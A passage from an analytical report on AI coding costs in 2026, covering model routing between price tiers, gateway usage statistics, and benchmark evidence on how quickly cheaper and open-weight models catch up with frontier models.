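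None of these companies reports having kept some engineers on the old arrangement for comparison. Any saving over time may therefore partly reflect price cuts, better models and spending limits introduced in the same months. Uber, for example, had recently limited employees to $1,500 a month for each coding tool, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (Willison, 2026). Such a limit holds down total spending however requests are routed. A company could isolate the effect of a cheaper default model by giving it to a random half of its engineers for a month.

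Ramp's partial substitute is to send a sample of real requests to a second model while the current one continues to serve users. This gives a fair comparison of cost and speed on single requests. It works less well for coding agents, because the second model sees a conversation that the first one produced, and its answer doesn't show how it would have handled the whole task.

The mix of work also affects the average cost of a session. Medisetty reports that a growing share of Uber's agent sessions start automatically, for jobs such as reviewing code or repairing failed builds. In a hypothetical example, sessions that engineers start cost $10 each and automatic ones cost $2. If the automatic share rises from 20% to 60%, the average cost falls by 38%, from $8.40 to $5.20, although neither kind of session has become cheaper. Such a shift could explain some of Uber's 52% fall. Uber also measured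 that fall from a peak in June, so it looks larger than it would from an ordinary month.

Published results are probably also better than typical ones. A company that sells a router has little reason to write about a customer who saved nothing, and a company whose trial failed may not write about it.

### Which models developers choose

Gateways are services that give software access to many models through one connection, and their data show that most of their traffic goes to cheap models. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in August 2026. *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that on OpenRouter, a larger gateway, Chinese models processed 61.2 trillion tokens in one September week, compared with 21.8 trillion for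 US models.

*AI模型遭遇消费降级*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, cites figures from The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers*. The ten leading high-performance models' share of OpenRouter usage fell from 55% in early 2025 to 14% in the third quarter of 2026. Their total use may not have fallen, because overall traffic grew quickly.

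*Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) analyzed about six weeks of OpenRouter data from August and September. About 80% of tokens went to models that charge less than $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3% went to models that charge $5 or more. Use of the $5-and-over group appeared to fall by 34% while the whole market grew by 68%, but one provider had cut a model's price from $5 to $2 during that time, which moved it out of the group. With that model counted at its old price, the group's traffic rose by 2%. Developers had therefore kept using expensive models, but nearly all the growth went to cheaper ones.

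Selland describes two other ways to misread the same data. OpenRouter lists only the 50 most-used models by name, so an older model's usage can seem to drop to zero when the model has only left the list. Several companies may also host the same open-weight model at different prices, so its recorded price can change when traffic moves from one host to another. One popular model's recorded price crossed the 10-cent threshold seven times in 40 days.

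Token counts also don't show how much money is spent on each model. In early December 2026, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was far ahead in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, with 77.8 trillion tokens in a week. Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth with 9.8 trillion, up 46% on the week before, and GPT-6 Luna was sixth with 7.4 trillion. Opus 5.5 processed only about a third more tokens than Luna, but its input price is 40 times as high. At list prices without caching, its traffic would cost roughly 50 times as much as Luna's. Neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra, the frontier models of that month, was in the top ten.

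These figures cover every kind of software that calls a language model, including chatbots and translation, so they are weak evidence about engineering. They also leave out engineers who use Claude Code or Codex through a direct account with the provider.

Inside companies, engineers seem to lean the other way, toward expensive models. These were the default at Databricks. One company told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that many of its developers chose the most expensive models in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, without realizing that Opus was only a few percent better than Sonnet. Some used up their budgets almost at once, and the company was working on blocking those models. The two patterns are compatible because a firm that builds a chatbot chooses its model once and pays for every request, while an engineer who picks a model from a menu usually spends the employer's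 money and loses time if the model fails.

There seems to be no good survey of how engineers divide tasks between tiers. Databricks' log analysis comes closest, but it measures how hard the requests were, not which model each one needed. Matan Grinberg, a co-founder of the coding-agent company Factory, guesses that open-weight models are good enough for about 60% of coding work, measured by spending on tokens. Factory sells a router, and Grinberg told Gergely that demand for it was "off the charts".

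### Automatic selection in coding tools

Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two widely used coding tools, each have an "Auto" setting that chooses the model for the user. Gergely described both in mid-2026. Cursor charges a fixed price whichever model Auto picks, and most models on the menu cost more. When Auto picks a cheap model, Cursor keeps the difference. The user gets a predictable bill, but Cursor has a reason to pick the cheapest model that users will tolerate, and the user has to deal with any failed attempt.

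Copilot's Auto feature chooses a model to suit the task. Gergely had heard little positive feedback about it, though he had asked only a few developers and doesn't give their reasons. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were available only on plans more expensive than Copilot Pro, so Auto presumably couldn't send a Pro user's hard tasks to either model.

Other companies sell routers for teams that use several tools. Factory's router chooses one model per session, and the company claims savings of 20 to 25%. Not Diamond, which also supplies the technology for OpenRouter's automatic router, claims about 30%. Weave works inside Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and sends requests it classifies as hard to frontier models and easy ones to open-weight models.

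Wendell and colleagues distinguish routers that choose a model for each request from those that choose one for a whole task. A per-request router can lose the benefit of the cache when it changes models. With a per-task router, one model handles "rename this component" from start to finish and another handles an open-ended question about reducing delays, so each keeps its own cache.

Faros objects that most routers choose only the model, although its own replay found that the harness also affects the result. Databricks' Omnigent, which is free to use, chooses both. An engineer works in one interface, and Omnigent passes the task to Claude Code, Codex or another harness with a suitable model. Wendell and colleagues argue that this also makes cheaper models easier to adopt, because engineers used to one company's harness are often reluctant to leave it.

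## How fast cheaper models catch up

Databricks credits its largest savings to adopting efficient new models soon after release. Each generation includes cheaper models that can do what only frontier models did before, so a division of work between tiers also goes out of date. Several groups have measured how quickly this happens, but few measured it on coding.

### The falling cost of a fixed score

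The broadest estimate, from Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), is that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Epoch picks a score on one test, such as 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level. For each date, it finds the cheapest way to reach that score with the models then on sale and calculates the cost per question. It repeats this for various scores on five benchmarks and estimates how fast the lowest cost falls.

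According to Roodman and Bye's summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025, at a cost of about $300 per thousand questions. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model of its generation, scored as well for about 40 cents per thousand, so work of this kind had moved from the frontier tier to the light tier.

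That fall works out at about 80-fold a year, much faster than the average. Roodman and Bye find that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for a new level of ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If coding follows the same pattern, costs will fall most in the coming year for newly possible jobs that only frontier models can do.

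The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, but not coding. The rate ranges from 7-fold a year on some game puzzles to 19-fold on some mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which included software engineering benchmarks, puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance.

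Most teams will not see their costs fall even 5-fold. The estimates follow the cheapest model at each date, so a team gets the full benefit only if it keeps switching to that model. They also leave out the time people spend reviewing code, and there is no reason to expect that to fall at the same rate.

### Light models and last year's coding benchmarks

The comparison between 2025 and 2026 is less exact for coding. In Deng and colleagues' 2025 results, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 43.6% of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks. In 2026, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna at extra-high effort solved 25 of 44 tasks (56.8%) on a corrected version of the benchmark. These results don't prove that Luna is better, because the tasks and harnesses differed and the margin of error with 44 tasks is about 15 points. But they suggest that a light model can now handle repairs that needed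 one of the strongest models on sale in 2025.

On FrontierCode 1.1, light models had caught up by November 2026 with models that were just below the top in July. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reported 46.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 43.0% for GPT-5.5 in July. Four months later, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) listed almost the same scores for two light models, 46.4% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 42.4% for GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic was already selling a stronger model than Opus 4.8, Fable 5, in July.

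### GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

The standard tier caught up even faster in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis measures the average cost of a task in its general Intelligence Index and publishes a separate Coding Agent Index. The table combines Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) with its November results. The cost of GPT-6.2 Sol and two of the coding gaps are calculated from the published differences, assuming Astra's figures didn't change.

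| Model | Reported | Cost per task | Intelligence Index, compared with GPT-6 Astra | Coding Agent Index, compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 September | $3.26 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | $1.05 | 5 points lower | about 5 points lower |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | $0.72 | 1 point lower | 2 points lower |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | about $0.50 | level | about 5 points lower |

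Ten weeks after Astra tied for first place, a standard-tier model, GPT-6.2 Sol, matched its overall score at about 15% of the cost per task. But on coding, GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points below the model it replaced, returning to GPT-6 Sol's September level. Artificial Analysis traces the drop mainly to a test of questions about a codebase, on which GPT-6.2 Sol left out key facts more often than its predecessor and scored 14 points lower. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) supports this finding, with GPT-6.2 Sol last of eight models on a similar test, SWE-Atlas QA. A team that uses Sol to explain unfamiliar code may therefore have received worse answers after upgrading.

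The newer Sol did better at writing code, where it appears to be about level with GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0. Cognition reports a score of 43.8% for Sol, compared with 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra a month earlier. The one-point difference means little, because Cognition's score for Claude Opus 5.5 rose by almost two points between the same two reports. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says Sol costs about a fifth as much as the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on this benchmark.

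### Small models and open-weight models

Models that a company can run on its own hardware have also improved quickly. In the AMD study, Zhou and colleagues found that the best SWE-bench Verified score among models with fewer than 40 billion parameters rose from near zero in 2024 to 61.2% in early 2026. They chose the 40 billion limit because smaller models often fit on a single graphics processor.

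Zhou and colleagues suggest two likely causes of the rise, though their study wasn't designed to test either. These are better reinforcement learning, in which a model writes code and learns from the results of running it, and better training data, including artificial examples. The rise appears in several model families, so it doesn't depend on one company's breakthrough. Some of it may also come from models having trained on the benchmark's public fixes. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports a similar trend on general tests, where the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

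Larger open-weight models are closer to the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each major open-weight release with the first publicly sold closed model to reach the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Kimi's weights. By 3 December 2026 the lag had grown to 93 days, because it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Amazon Ergo, the leading US open-weight model, was 177 days behind. These figures come from a general index. The lag at release has not declined steadily. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in 2026.

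There seems to be no equally recent estimate for coding alone. The nearest is in the September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which uses METR's time-horizon data. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, estimates that the best open models lag the best closed ones by about 4.4 months. At any given date, the closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long, for example 12 hours instead of 7. In cybersecurity, the lag is 6 to 7 months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

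The lag also depends on the kind of coding. In Cognition's November results, Kimi K3.1 scored 59.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, not far below Opus 5.5 at 65.8%. But on FrontierCode 2.0, Kimi scored 19.9% and Opus scored 47.3%. A team could reasonably use this open model for command-line jobs but not for changes that maintainers have to accept.

Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Mozilla finds that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But such forecasts are unreliable. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index. Dborin didn't trust the forecast of zero lag, because the average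 lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the gap between closed and open models repeatedly opens and closes, rather than following one continuous trend. In their account, a closed lab makes an advance and pulls ahead, then other labs work out how it was done and catch up. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and test each with benchmarks from its own time. The time open models took to match the first closed model halved from each era to the next, though three eras provide only two such comparisons.

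### SWE-2 on easier and harder tests

Cognition's SWE-2 shows how a cheaper model can match the frontier on some coding benchmarks while remaining far behind on others. Cognition built it from the open-weight model Kimi K3 by reinforcement learning. Each practice attempt earned a reward

R = S − λₑ · C,

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, C is the cost of the attempt, and λₑ is a penalty set separately for each reasoning effort level e. Of two successful attempts at the same effort, the cheaper one therefore earns more, and the model learns to avoid unnecessary steps. At medium effort, SWE-2 typically made its first edit after 18 steps, compared with 48 for the older SWE-1.7. It scored higher than SWE-1.7 and cost 81% less.

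Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), from September, gives these scores:

| Benchmark | SWE-2 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 50.0% | 50.9% | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.0% | 67.4% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 92.8% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 27.3% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

On FrontierCode 1.1, SWE-2 scored within a point of Fable 5.1 and cost 64% less. But on the newest terminal benchmark, it solved about half as many tasks as the two frontier models, so a buyer who looked only at the first three rows would underestimate the benefit of paying for either one.

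In October, Cognition released a harder version of FrontierCode, whose reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than the original's. The gap widened on this version too. The Haiku and Luna rows below come from Cognition's SWE-2 Flash results, and the others from Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026).

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
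| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 18.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42.4% | 21.9% | 20.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between SWE-2 and Astra grew from 3 points to 19, and the gap between Haiku and Astra grew from 7 to 15. Partly this is because people design new benchmarks to separate current models. The harder version also tests whether an agent fixes every copy of a bug when the report mentions only one, which the shop with several export functions would need.

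The gap on the harder test didn't last long either. On 24 November, four weeks after Cognition published FrontierCode 2.0, it reported 41.3% for SWE-2.1, close to Astra's score. But Cognition runs this benchmark and trains the model, and Pan and colleagues say the company applies its principles of good engineering to both. Kimi K3.1 scored less than half as much as SWE-2.1 on FrontierCode 2.0 but almost ten points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.1, so some of SWE-2.1's gain may be specific to the kind of work Cognition grades.

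### Why the frontier tier keeps its use

Some tasks have a fixed standard of correctness. Once a shop's export correctly handles names with commas, such as "Lopez, Ana", a stronger model can't improve the result much, so the task can move down a tier as soon as a cheaper model does it reliably. But stronger models also make longer and vaguer tasks worth attempting, and those start on the frontier tier. A team may therefore move many tasks to cheaper models each year and still spend as much on frontier models as before.

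A cheaper model that matches an old frontier model's benchmark score may not match it on a team's own work. When Epoch AI graded models on its staff's assignments, it found a wide gap between two that roughly tie on its benchmark index.

OpenAI argues in *A scorecard for the AI age* that a frontier model may be the best value even for a routine request if it gets the answer right the first time, which saves retries and review. Token costs alone rarely support this, because under the break-even rule a model that costs 15% as much has to solve only a little over 15% of the requests. The argument is stronger where checking is expensive or misses mistakes.

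Frontier prices also rise and fall. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra launched in September at $10 for input and $50 for output, 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, previously OpenAI's strongest model. Yet Astra matched Fable 5.1's overall score at about 40% of the cost per task, which implies that Fable cost about $8 a task. At $0.72 a task, GPT-6.1 Sol had to solve only 9% of tasks to be worth trying before Fable, but 22% to be worth trying before Astra. In November, OpenAI cut the frontier price again, charging 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60% less for text the model has already read. A cheaper model can therefore stop being worth trying first only because the model used when it fails has become cheaper.
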